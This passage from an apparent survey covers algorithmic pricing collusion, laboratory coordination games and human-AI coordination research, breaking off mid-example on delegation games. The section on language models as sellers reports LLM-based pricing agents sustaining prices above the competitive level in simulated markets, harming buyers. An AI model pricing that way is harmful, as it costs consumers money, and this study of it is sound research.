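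They measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit level − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 under perfect collusion. If both petrol stations charged 5, each would earn €350 and the profit gain would be 75%, even though the markup is only halfway from 4 to 6. Profit changes little near its maximum, so a high profit gain can overstate how far prices have risen.

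The profit gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and 85% in the combination that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Both sellers were playing best replies in about half of the sessions with that combination, and were close to best replies in the rest.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues froze the learned strategies and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first seller, free to choose again, also priced low. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Cutting the price reduced the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both prices fell below the first seller's reduced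 price, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the old price.

Two controls support this reading. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, made only modest profit gains. Sellers that gave little weight to the future also gained little. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding to the available prices.

The simulated market was simple, though, and the sellers learned slowly. With typical settings they needed 850,000 periods, or about 97 years if they set one price an hour. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%, and fewer than a tenth of sessions reached an equilibrium. The coordination was also specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain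 dropped from 85% to about 20%, although the sellers recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### High prices without punishment

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Prices can also be high because the sellers have not learned to compete. In a 2008 experiment cited by Calvano and colleagues, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let Q-learners choose how much to produce. The learners restricted output most when they had no memory, so punishment cannot explain the restriction.

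In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) repeated the price-cut test with faster learners. The sellers used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network sets prices and another estimates their value. These networks generalise from one price to nearby ones, whereas a Q-table learns about each price separately. After 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices, the average profit gain across 100 runs was about 30%. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in those cases the rival typically retaliated for one period before prices gradually recovered.

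This is weaker evidence of learned punishment than it appears. Sellers that priced at random would have had a profit gain of about 40%. The share of unprofitable cuts was also higher early in training, at 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller can pass the test by pricing competitively, because undercutting then brings little or no gain. Frick also reports that another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could exploit this, so the high prices are a failure to learn and not an equilibrium.

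Simpler software can also arrive at high prices. Many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that would maximise profit on that curve. Suppose a petrol station does this while the other station's markup stays near 4 cents. Its sales follow the line 16 − 2p, where p is its own markup, and it sets a markup of 4 cents. If the two markups have always risen and fallen together, the station seems to lose only 1,000 litres for each extra cent instead of 2,000, because the other station's increase sends some drivers back. Its sales then follow 12 − p, and it sets a markup of 6 cents. If each station's markup tends to move by r cents when the other's moves by one cent, two stations using this method settle at markups of 12/(3 − r) cents. Neither station can punish a price cut, because neither looks at the other's price.

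Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, proved that this correlation can arise even if firms begin with independent random prices. If the firms' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices move in the same direction and stay correlated. With two firms, at least a quarter of possible starting averages have this effect. In the limiting case of equal averages and very little random variation, petrol stations that started between 4 and 6 would keep their starting prices, while stations that started below 4 would end at 6. Baek and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level in simulations based on the Boston rental market.

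Their firms stop experimenting after the initial phase. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that keep experimenting. If the random price variation never fades, it breaks the correlation and prices converge to the competitive level. If the variation fades at the same rate for both sellers, prices end above the competitive level in most simulated runs, but if the rates differ, prices cluster around that level. Wu and Zeevi proved that a seller earns more by including its rivals' prices in its demand estimate, and that prices become competitive when every seller does so. But these better-informed sellers maximise only their next period's revenue, so the model excludes learned punishment.

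In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) modelled the choice of algorithm settings as a game between two designers. Each designer chose a Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor from 1,000 combinations. Each designer's payoff was the average profit over 40,000 rounds, including losses from exploration. In the only equilibrium between the designers, prices were slightly above the competitive level. Competing designers would not have chosen the most collusive pairs of settings, so Carissimo and colleagues argue that strong algorithmic collusion requires explicit coordination. That conclusion is broad for a study of one game with seven possible prices, in which the seller with the lower price serves every buyer. Even if it holds more widely, a platform that supplied software to both sellers could choose collusive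 settings for them.

Drivers who pay 6 lose the same amount whatever the cause, but the cause affects how long the high price is likely to last. If it comes from a mistaken demand estimate, a station that improves its software can profit by undercutting the others, but not if their software has learned to punish undercutting.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without any training in the market. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues put agents based on GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' duopoly and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. Their written plans showed concern about price wars.

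*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets in which the sellers run on different models. It used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods and could see the previous 20 periods and their own short notes. The competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods of 20 runs. Consumer surplus is scaled from 0% at the joint-profit price to 100% at the competitive price.

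| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Consumer surplus | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 21% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −19% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 76% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −11% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −1% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 32% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 69% | 16 |
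| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 94% | 5 |

The profit gain alone cannot distinguish fierce competition from overpricing. In the GPT market, it was below zero because prices had drifted so high that many buyers left. Sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price, and buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

Learned punishment does not explain the high prices well either. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. At the joint-profit price, a seller that undercut to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period if the others did not react. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the sellers did not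 look for such gains.

In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the possible gain from collusion to DeepSeek in every period. As a result, Gemini held the price up but earned less than DeepSeek, which followed just below it.

Lee's results on mixing are less certain than the differences between single-model markets. None of the seven effects of mixing was significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the fall in the market with one of each model was significant on a second test. Lee also used a single prompt, and larger models may behave differently.

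### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins (retail price minus cost). They had no record of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes happened around 2017.

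Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from stations that do not. For example, a station might buy the software because it expects its local market to become more profitable, in which case its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, because a brand-wide decision is less likely to depend on one station's local conditions.

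Stations without local competitors did not raise their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted them. Frick puts the rise at almost a third and says it took a couple of years, much less time than Q-learners need in simulation.

This pattern rules out better demand forecasting as the only reason the software raised margins, because stations without competitors should then have gained too, and so should a single adopter in a market of two. Other explanations remain possible. A headquarters that buys software may change its pricing strategy at the same time, and the method may have misidentified some adopters. Competitors may also have used the same supplier. In a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss the concern that a software company could act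 as a hub through which its customers coordinate.

Even a perfect measurement of the rise would not show which equilibrium the stations had reached, or whether they had reached one. Suppose an economist sees both stations in the example charging 5 and knows their costs and the demand curve exactly. The stations might have mistaken demand estimates, which would lead them to settle at 5 if r were 0.6. They might answer any price cut with permanent competitive pricing, which could sustain 5 as an equilibrium if their discount factor were at least 0.27. Or someone might have programmed both to match each other's price. To tell these cases apart, the economist would have to know how each program responds to prices that its rival has not charged. Calvano and colleagues could test that by forcing a price cut, but outside researchers cannot do so with a working petrol station.

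### Online retail

A study by Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson found that more than a third of the Amazon sellers of some 1,600 bestselling products had automated their prices by 2015. Leon Musolff later found price patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement. However, many of the pricing programs follow rules that a person has set, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent, so the patterns are not direct evidence of learning.

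Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online sellers of over-the-counter medicines. Some sellers could change prices much faster than others, and Brown and MacKay showed that such a difference can raise every seller's price without collusion. If one petrol station sets its markup first and the other always gives its best reply, the slower station does best to charge about 4.29, because it knows that the faster one will partly match its increase. The faster station charges 4.07. Both markups are above 4, and daily profits rise from €320 each to €321 and €332. In the German study, however, margins did not rise when only one of the two stations in a market adopted the software, so a difference in speed alone does not explain the German study's results.

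### What regulators can test

Regulators may be able to examine pricing algorithms that researchers cannot. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's algorithm and test how it responds to forced price cuts in a simulation of its market. Regulators would need the trained programs of all the competitors, because learned coordination is specific to each pair of programs, and a program tested against an unfamiliar partner might look competitive.

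Hartline and co-authors proposed a different audit in 2024, which uses data that the algorithm collects while it sets prices. It tests whether the seller has swap regret, meaning that it could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. Two petrol stations that both set a markup of 6 would fail. Each earns €360 a day but would earn €405 if it cut its markup to 4.5 while the other stayed at 6, so its regret is €45 a day. If both set the competitive markup of 4, regret would be zero. The auditor needs no evidence of communication or punishment, and stations that set a markup of 6 because of a mistaken demand estimate would fail too.

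The result depends on the seller's costs. If a station's true cost were 3 cents a litre higher than the auditor believed, charging 6 would be its best reply, so it would have no regret. The auditor also has to know what other prices would have earned, which is difficult if the seller never tried them. A small regret also doesn't guarantee a competitive price. In the example with one faster station, the slower station's regret is only about €1.40 a day.

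Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose changing the training instead. They define collusion as an outcome that sellers sustain by punishment and that leaves a third party, such as buyers, worse off than at the competitive equilibrium. During training, each seller receives a penalty that grows with the difference between its pricing after a rival cooperates and its pricing after a rival defects. In simulations, this greatly reduced collusion between Q-learners. But the penalty can also discourage ordinary competition, since a seller's best reply to a rival's price cut may be to lower its own price. It would have no effect on sellers that ignore their rivals' prices, such as those of Baek and colleagues.

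That limitation applies to legal rules as well. Some legal scholars have proposed banning algorithms that base their prices on rivals' past prices. Such a ban would prevent the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed but still allow the mistaken demand estimates that can take prices to the joint-profit level. It would also stop sellers from correcting those estimates, and in Wu and Zeevi's model those corrections make prices competitive.

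In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (July 2026), Hartline, Wang and Zhang objected to rules that try to suppress every implicit exchange of information between algorithms. They call information valuable if a player can use it to earn more than its best fixed action would. For any learner without swap regret and any opponent from a broad class of gradual learners, they constructed games in which play keeps generating valuable information. A rule against all such information would therefore ban learners that make full use of their own experience, including ones that would pass the audit.

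The theorem shows that such games exist, but not that ordinary price competition is one of them. Hartline and colleagues cite proofs that some learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in certain pricing games, and at a Nash equilibrium there is no valuable information of this kind. The theorem also concerns information that arises from each player's own payoffs, so it doesn't justify letting competitors pool private sales data through a shared supplier.

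### Where the law stands

In many countries, competition law prohibits agreements between competitors but not high prices that each firm maintains because it expects the others to react. Carissimo and colleagues quote a US appeals court, which explained in 1988 that such pricing is lawful because it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it, not because it is desirable.

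Recent enforcement and legislation have focused mainly on software that competitors share. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of competitors' private data. California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law covers common pricing algorithms that firms use as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or that one firm coerces another into following. New York's covers software that coordinates residential rents. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further. Two petrol stations would still generally not be breaking US antitrust law if their separately built programs had each learned to charge 6 with no agreement and no shared data.

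## Studies with people as players, partners and judges

Market data can show what pricing software charges, but not how people would play the same games or which outcomes they would choose. Laboratory experiments can measure both, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can ask the players what they think of the result.

### When the lowest effort counts

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave groups of 14 to 16 students a larger version of the stag hunt. In each round, every student privately chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

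0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

If every student chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone, because extra effort is wasted and each step down costs 20 cents but saves only 10. The game therefore has seven pure equilibria, and every student earns the most in the one where all choose 7.

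Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that the students' first choices were widely spread, but that 72% reached effort 1, the worst equilibrium, within ten rounds. When the experimenters then made effort free, 96% reached effort 7 by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds, despite the recent success.

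Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When students kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds. Choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

Choosing 7 is riskier in a larger group. Suppose a student is deciding between 7 and 1, and expects each of the others to choose 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. This requires p to be above 50% in a pair and above 95% in a group of 15.

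The noisy learners discussed earlier would do no better in a large group. This is a potential game, with

φ = 0.20 × (lowest effort) − 0.10 × (sum of all efforts).

If all n players choose effort e, the potential is (0.20 − 0.10n)e. For n above 2, the potential is highest at effort 1, so log-linear learning with little noise selects the worst equilibrium. For n = 2, it is zero at all seven equilibria, so log-linear learning favours none of them. This fits the pairs whose efforts drifted, but not the fixed pairs whose efforts rose to 7. A student with a fixed partner has an extra reason to choose a high effort, because it may persuade the partner to do the same in later rounds. This resembles opponent shaping, and it works much less well when 14 other people all have to be persuaded.

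Crawford also describes a related game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one cautious student could not pull the whole group to a low payoff. Groups of nine nearly always settled at the equilibrium matching their first median, so the outcome depended on the starting point, as it does for gradient learners.

### What brings back the better equilibrium

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception. Groups did better when effort cost less, when the best equilibrium paid more, or when players could raise their effort in smaller steps over more rounds. Roberto Weber found that large groups could sustain high effort if they started small and grew slowly, as long as newcomers knew the group's history. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer charged players a fee to take part,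 which also restored the good equilibrium. Any equilibrium that paid less than the fee guaranteed a loss, and players seem to have expected one another to avoid it.

Messages also help players coordinate, though how much depends on the payoffs. Russell Cooper and colleagues used a stag hunt in which a shared stag was worth 1,000 points and a hare was always worth 800. Players often failed to coordinate on the stag without messages, and still failed fairly often when only one of them could send a message. When both could, the failures disappeared. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared this game with one where a hare was worth 900 if the other player hunted the stag and 700 otherwise. Aumann's argument against trusting promises applies only to the second game, and promises did less to bring about the stag equilibrium there, which supported his argument.

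The strongest evidence against a general human preference for the safe equilibrium comes from Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Their players faced 75 successive stag hunts. A shared stag paid 1, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and the experimenters drew a new value for the hare between 0 and 1 each round. They also shuffled the labels of the actions, so players could not learn to repeat one button. When the hare was worth more than one half, which made it the risk-dominant choice, players still chose the stag 65% of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90% of the time in the last ten. They seem to have learned the principle of choosing the outcome that was best for both. Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory predicts this behaviour, but Harsanyi's later theory does not.

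Devetag and Ortmann extend their conclusion to coordination outside the laboratory, which is harder to justify because, as they acknowledge, experimenters have rarely matched payoffs to those of real situations. The experiments do establish that small changes in group size, history or communication can move people from one equilibrium to another without changing the set of equilibria.

### The payoffs people act on

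So far, the money has stood for what players want. The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut drew a distinction in 1978 between the "given matrix", which contains the payoffs that the rules assign, and the "effective matrix", which contains the outcomes as each player values them. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to learning agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs change as follows, with the row player's action first:

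| Row player cares about | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (given matrix) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the other's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Own payoff minus the other's | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

For a player who cares only about the other's payoff, cooperation is better whatever the other does. Two such players cooperate in a single round, which is an equilibrium of the game as they see it. The stag hunt can change just as much. A player who wants to be ahead assigns a value of 0 to sharing a stag and 3 to catching a hare while the other waits for the stag. By this measure, hunting hare is always better than hunting the stag, so the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

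Pareto efficiency also depends on whether the matrix shows money or the players' utilities. When one player defects on a cooperator, the payoffs of 0 and 5 are efficient in money. But under the earlier penalty for out-earning the other player, that outcome is worth only 2.5 to the defector, so both players prefer mutual cooperation and the outcome is inefficient. An experimenter who knows only the monetary payoffs can therefore misjudge which outcomes are equilibria and which are efficient.

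McKee and colleagues gave agents a target for how reward should be divided between themselves and others, and penalised them for missing it. In an orchard game, populations of pure altruists earned reward worth 1,553 apples per episode on average, compared with 588 for selfish populations. However, the altruists scored only 0.29 for equality, where 1 means equal rewards, compared with 0.90 for the selfish populations. Every altruist wanted the reward to go to others, so most left the apples and a few agents ate most of them.

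### A perfect score with only one partner

An equilibrium is a property of a joint policy, so an agent can lose it by changing partners. Suppose two agents each pick one of ten symbols. They both receive 1 if they match on any of the first nine symbols, 0.9 if they match on the tenth, and nothing if they differ. Matching on any of the first nine is a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, and two agents trained together will usually settle on one of these at random and score 1 every time. Agents from different training runs, when paired, match only about one time in nine and average 0.11.

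In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used a game like this to introduce Other-Play, a method for training agents to play with partners they haven't trained with. During training, the method randomly relabels interchangeable actions for one of the partners. An agent can no longer rely on "the third symbol", because that symbol may be labelled the seventh for its partner. Any of the first nine symbols then earns 1/9 on average, while the tenth, which is distinguishable from the rest, earns 0.9. Agents from separate runs all choose the tenth. This equilibrium is inefficient, but with new partners these agents score about eight times as much as agents that learned an efficient equilibrium.

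Other-Play requires knowing which actions are interchangeable, but people seldom see actions that way. Most people trying to name the same city as a stranger would pick a famous one. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed in 1994 that people match far more often when they are trying to than when they just pick an answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) adapts their experiment to compare people with language models, and adds a condition in which the aim is to give different answers.

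The cooking game Overcooked has become the usual test of play with human partners. Two cooks share a cramped kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup for a joint reward. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with people. These agents had learned to expect a partner who moved exactly as they would, so people, who moved differently, got in their way. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human games did better with people.

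### Staying close to human play

Another approach keeps the agent's own policy near the human one. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used it in 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support to win it. They first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. Their agents then maximised expected reward minus a penalty, λ times a measure of how far their policy had moved from τ. The resulting probability of an action a is proportional to

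τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward against the other players. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it follow the reward.

A game with two symbols, A and B, shows how the penalty can select an equilibrium. Suppose matching pays 1 and people choose A nine times out of ten. Two agents start out both choosing B and repeatedly update by this formula. With λ = 0.5, the human preference for A outweighs the advantage of matching on B, and the agents end up choosing A about 98% of the time. With λ = 0.1, they stay at B, where they still match each other perfectly but each would match a person only one time in ten.

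In a tournament of 200 Diplomacy games with 62 people, two versions of the agent had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Players could not send messages, so the agents had to coordinate through their moves alone. But being compatible with people is a different aim from reaching a good outcome. In the minimum-effort game, a policy that imitated experienced large groups would choose effort 1, the lowest level, and a strong penalty for departing from that policy would keep the agent there.

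### Recent tests with human partners

Agents trained by the same method can still differ in small choices. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, examined Overcooked agents that had each trained with copies of themselves. When standing below a pot with an onion, some agents tended to walk left and others to move up to the pot. A partner who expects the wrong move loses time or blocks the way.

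Zhang and colleagues used these differences in training. They first trained the varied set of agents across many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them in kitchens of the same kind. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which is hard without anticipating the partner. In a simpler foraging task with an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal locations, an agent trained on varied environments but only with itself earned about half as much reward as the new agent.

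In the human test, 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, even though it had never seen the kitchens and four of the other agents had trained on them. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The result is good evidence that variety in training helps, at least for short games with a shared reward.

Other studies of the same game had similar results. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which had 119 participants, an agent that inferred its partner's strategy achieved higher team scores than two other strong agents. The experimenters slowed the agents to human speed, so faster play does not explain the scores. In *CooT* (2025), half of the 36 participants preferred the agent that adapted to them during play. But success with other agents is still a poor predictor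 of success with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people and found that scores were generally lower than with AI partners, which it attributes to differences in the players' experience.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game with more conflict. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their paths crossed. Each player began with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50 points, while a collision wiped out both scores and cost the vehicle 100 points and the pedestrian 150. Either player can go first efficiently as long as the other gives way smoothly, so efficiency does not determine who should go first.

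Crawford uses a game between two drivers at an intersection to show what players lose when nothing distinguishes them. Each driver earns 1 if one goes and the other stops, and nothing otherwise. Without anything to distinguish them, the stable pattern is for half of all drivers to go, and they average 0.5. A traffic light lets them earn 1 every time. In Yang and colleagues' game, players could use positions and speeds to coordinate instead of a light. From 3,456 games between 96 people, the researchers identified three features of successful crossings: the outcome became predictable early, one player pressed ahead while the other yielded, and the player in the better position usually went first.

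They put these principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained small, fast policies to copy its decisions. With human partners, the policy based on the three principles earned a total score 43% higher than pairs of people had, and nearly four times that of a policy based on a plain description of the task. In simulated games, agents trained to imitate the human players did worse than the policy based on the three principles. The imitators trained only on the best human games did worst, perhaps because those games had no examples of recovering from a bad start.

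The comparison with people makes the agent look somewhat better than it is. A policy that simply put avoiding collisions first came within 12% of the best total, so it also beat the human pairs, by about 28%. Much of the agent's gain over people could therefore have come from caution. Yang and colleagues also paid the people in their original games by final rank, which gave players a reason to want their opponents to score badly. Their effective payoffs may therefore have been more competitive than the points.

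### Voting on how to divide the proceeds

As judges, people can say which outcome they prefer, including between outcomes that are all efficient. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game. In each round, players chose how many of their coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players. With one rich player who has 10 coins and three poor ones who have 2 each, three standard rules give these payouts if everybody contributes everything:

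| Rule | Rich player | Each poor player | Who gains by holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 | Everyone |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 16 | 3.2 | Nobody |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | The rich player |

The group earns 25.6 coins in every row, the most it can, so the three outcomes have equal total welfare. They differ in who gets what and in whether people will keep contributing. Under equal shares, each coin returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The second rule, which Koster and colleagues call libertarian, returns 1.6 for each coin, so full contribution is a Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. The third rule, which they call liberal egalitarian, divides the fund equally only as long as the rich player accepts 6.4 coins instead of keeping 10.

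They then trained a neural network to find a rule that people would vote for. To get enough practice games, they simulated players that imitated the contributions and votes of real ones. The learned rule paid players mostly according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under one of the standard rules, then voted on which to play again for more money. The learned rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one.

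The libertarian rule lost even when all four players had 10 coins. In that case its equilibrium gives everyone 16 coins, an efficient and equal outcome with the highest possible total, yet 60% of the votes went to the learned rule. Contributions under the libertarian rule had to rise over the rounds, so voters were judging the games they had played rather than the equilibrium, and a designer who compared only the equilibria would not have predicted the vote.

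Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but with simulated independent learners, which raised their own return by gradient steps and treated the others' contributions as fixed. With unequal endowments, this rule paid mainly the three poor players. When people played under it, the rich players contributed less and everyone ended up worse off, including the poor players the rule was supposed to please. Overall, 57% of people voted for the rule trained on human behaviour. With equal endowments there was no reliable difference, so the gradient learners were an adequate stand-in for people in that case.

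The best predictor of a vote was which rule the player expected to be better for them personally, so these votes are not disinterested judgements of fairness. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that, with three poor players and one rich one, a rule can win votes at the minority's expense. They did not hold a vote on a rule trained to maximise the group's total. In a later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained a rule for allocating a shared resource that increased people's total surplus. The rule gave players more when the resource was plentiful, and temporarily gave less to those who did not contribute back to it.

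### Judging outcomes from outside

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people with no stake in the result. Participants read about three proposals that would help three equally large groups of patients, and chose the best compromise. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
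|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Pareto efficiency rules out only the first proposal, because the third is at least as good for every group. Of the remaining two, the second has the higher sum and the third has the higher product. In cases where the two measures disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum when participants saw only the numbers. When they also saw charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product, even when the only chart showed the sum as an area, which should have made the sum easier to see.

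The word "compromise" may have nudged people towards balanced proposals, and all the participants were adults in the United States. But a simple taste for equality does not explain the answers. Moore and colleagues also tested a rule that depends only on the worst-off group and a range of rules that subtract a penalty for inequality from the sum. Where these rules favoured a different proposal from the product rule, people preferred the one with the higher product.

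Two-thirds of the votes in the investment game went against equal shares, whereas most people chose proposals like the equal one in the medical example. The benefits in the medical example were fixed, so dividing them equally did not discourage anyone from producing them. People can also have several kinds of fairness in mind at once. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), a robot divided tasks between each participant and a teammate. Participants rated separately whether the division was fair given what each was best at, given what each preferred to do, and overall.

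## Whether either standard can stand for what people want

A designer can know every agent's reward function and still not know which outcome to aim for. In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues studied four drivers who each want to get from S to E as quickly as possible. One route goes through A. Its first road takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and its second always takes 45 minutes. The other route goes through B and has the same two types of road in reverse order. A shortcut from A to B takes no time and lets drivers avoid both 45-minute roads.

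The shortcut is the quickest choice whatever the others do, so all four drivers take it at the only equilibrium. Kwon and colleagues also supposed that the designer cares about emissions. Each route's emissions are the number of cars minus the number of trees, but never below zero. Each of the two ordinary routes has one tree, and the shortcut route has two.

| Outcome | Via A | Via B | Shortcut | Average commute | Emissions |
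|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 4 | 80 minutes | 2 |
| Shortest average commute | 2 | 2 | 0 | 65 minutes | 2 |
| Lowest emissions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 67.5 minutes | 0 |

Anyone who knows the commute times can work out the equilibrium and the shortest average commute. The outcome with the lowest emissions depends on where the trees are, which doesn't affect anyone's commute. If all four trees were on the shortcut route, emissions would be lowest when every driver took it, and the equilibrium would be what the designer wanted.

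A standard that depends only on the rewards cannot always identify the outcome a designer wants. Suppose two designers specify the same reward functions, but no outcome is best for both of them. The rewards determine which joint policies are equilibria, which are efficient and which have the highest welfare, so each standard gives both designers the same answer, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

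If the designer's objective depends only on the agents' returns, and rises whenever one agent's return rises and no other's falls, then the best outcome must be efficient, because any outcome that dominated it would score higher. But a reward may misstate what the agent's owner wants, or the outcome may affect people who have no agent, and in either case the objective depends on more than the returns. Even if neither problem arises, the designer still has to choose among the efficient outcomes. The same assumptions don't guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium, and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it isn't.

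### Rewards that misstate the task

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's reward for taking the autobahn is 6 if it is alone there and 3 if both cars choose it. For the beachfront, the rewards are 2 and 0. Suppose the second car's passenger agrees with these numbers, but the first car's passenger prefers the scenery and has the same values with the two roads swapped.

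| First car, second car | Cars' rewards | Value to the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

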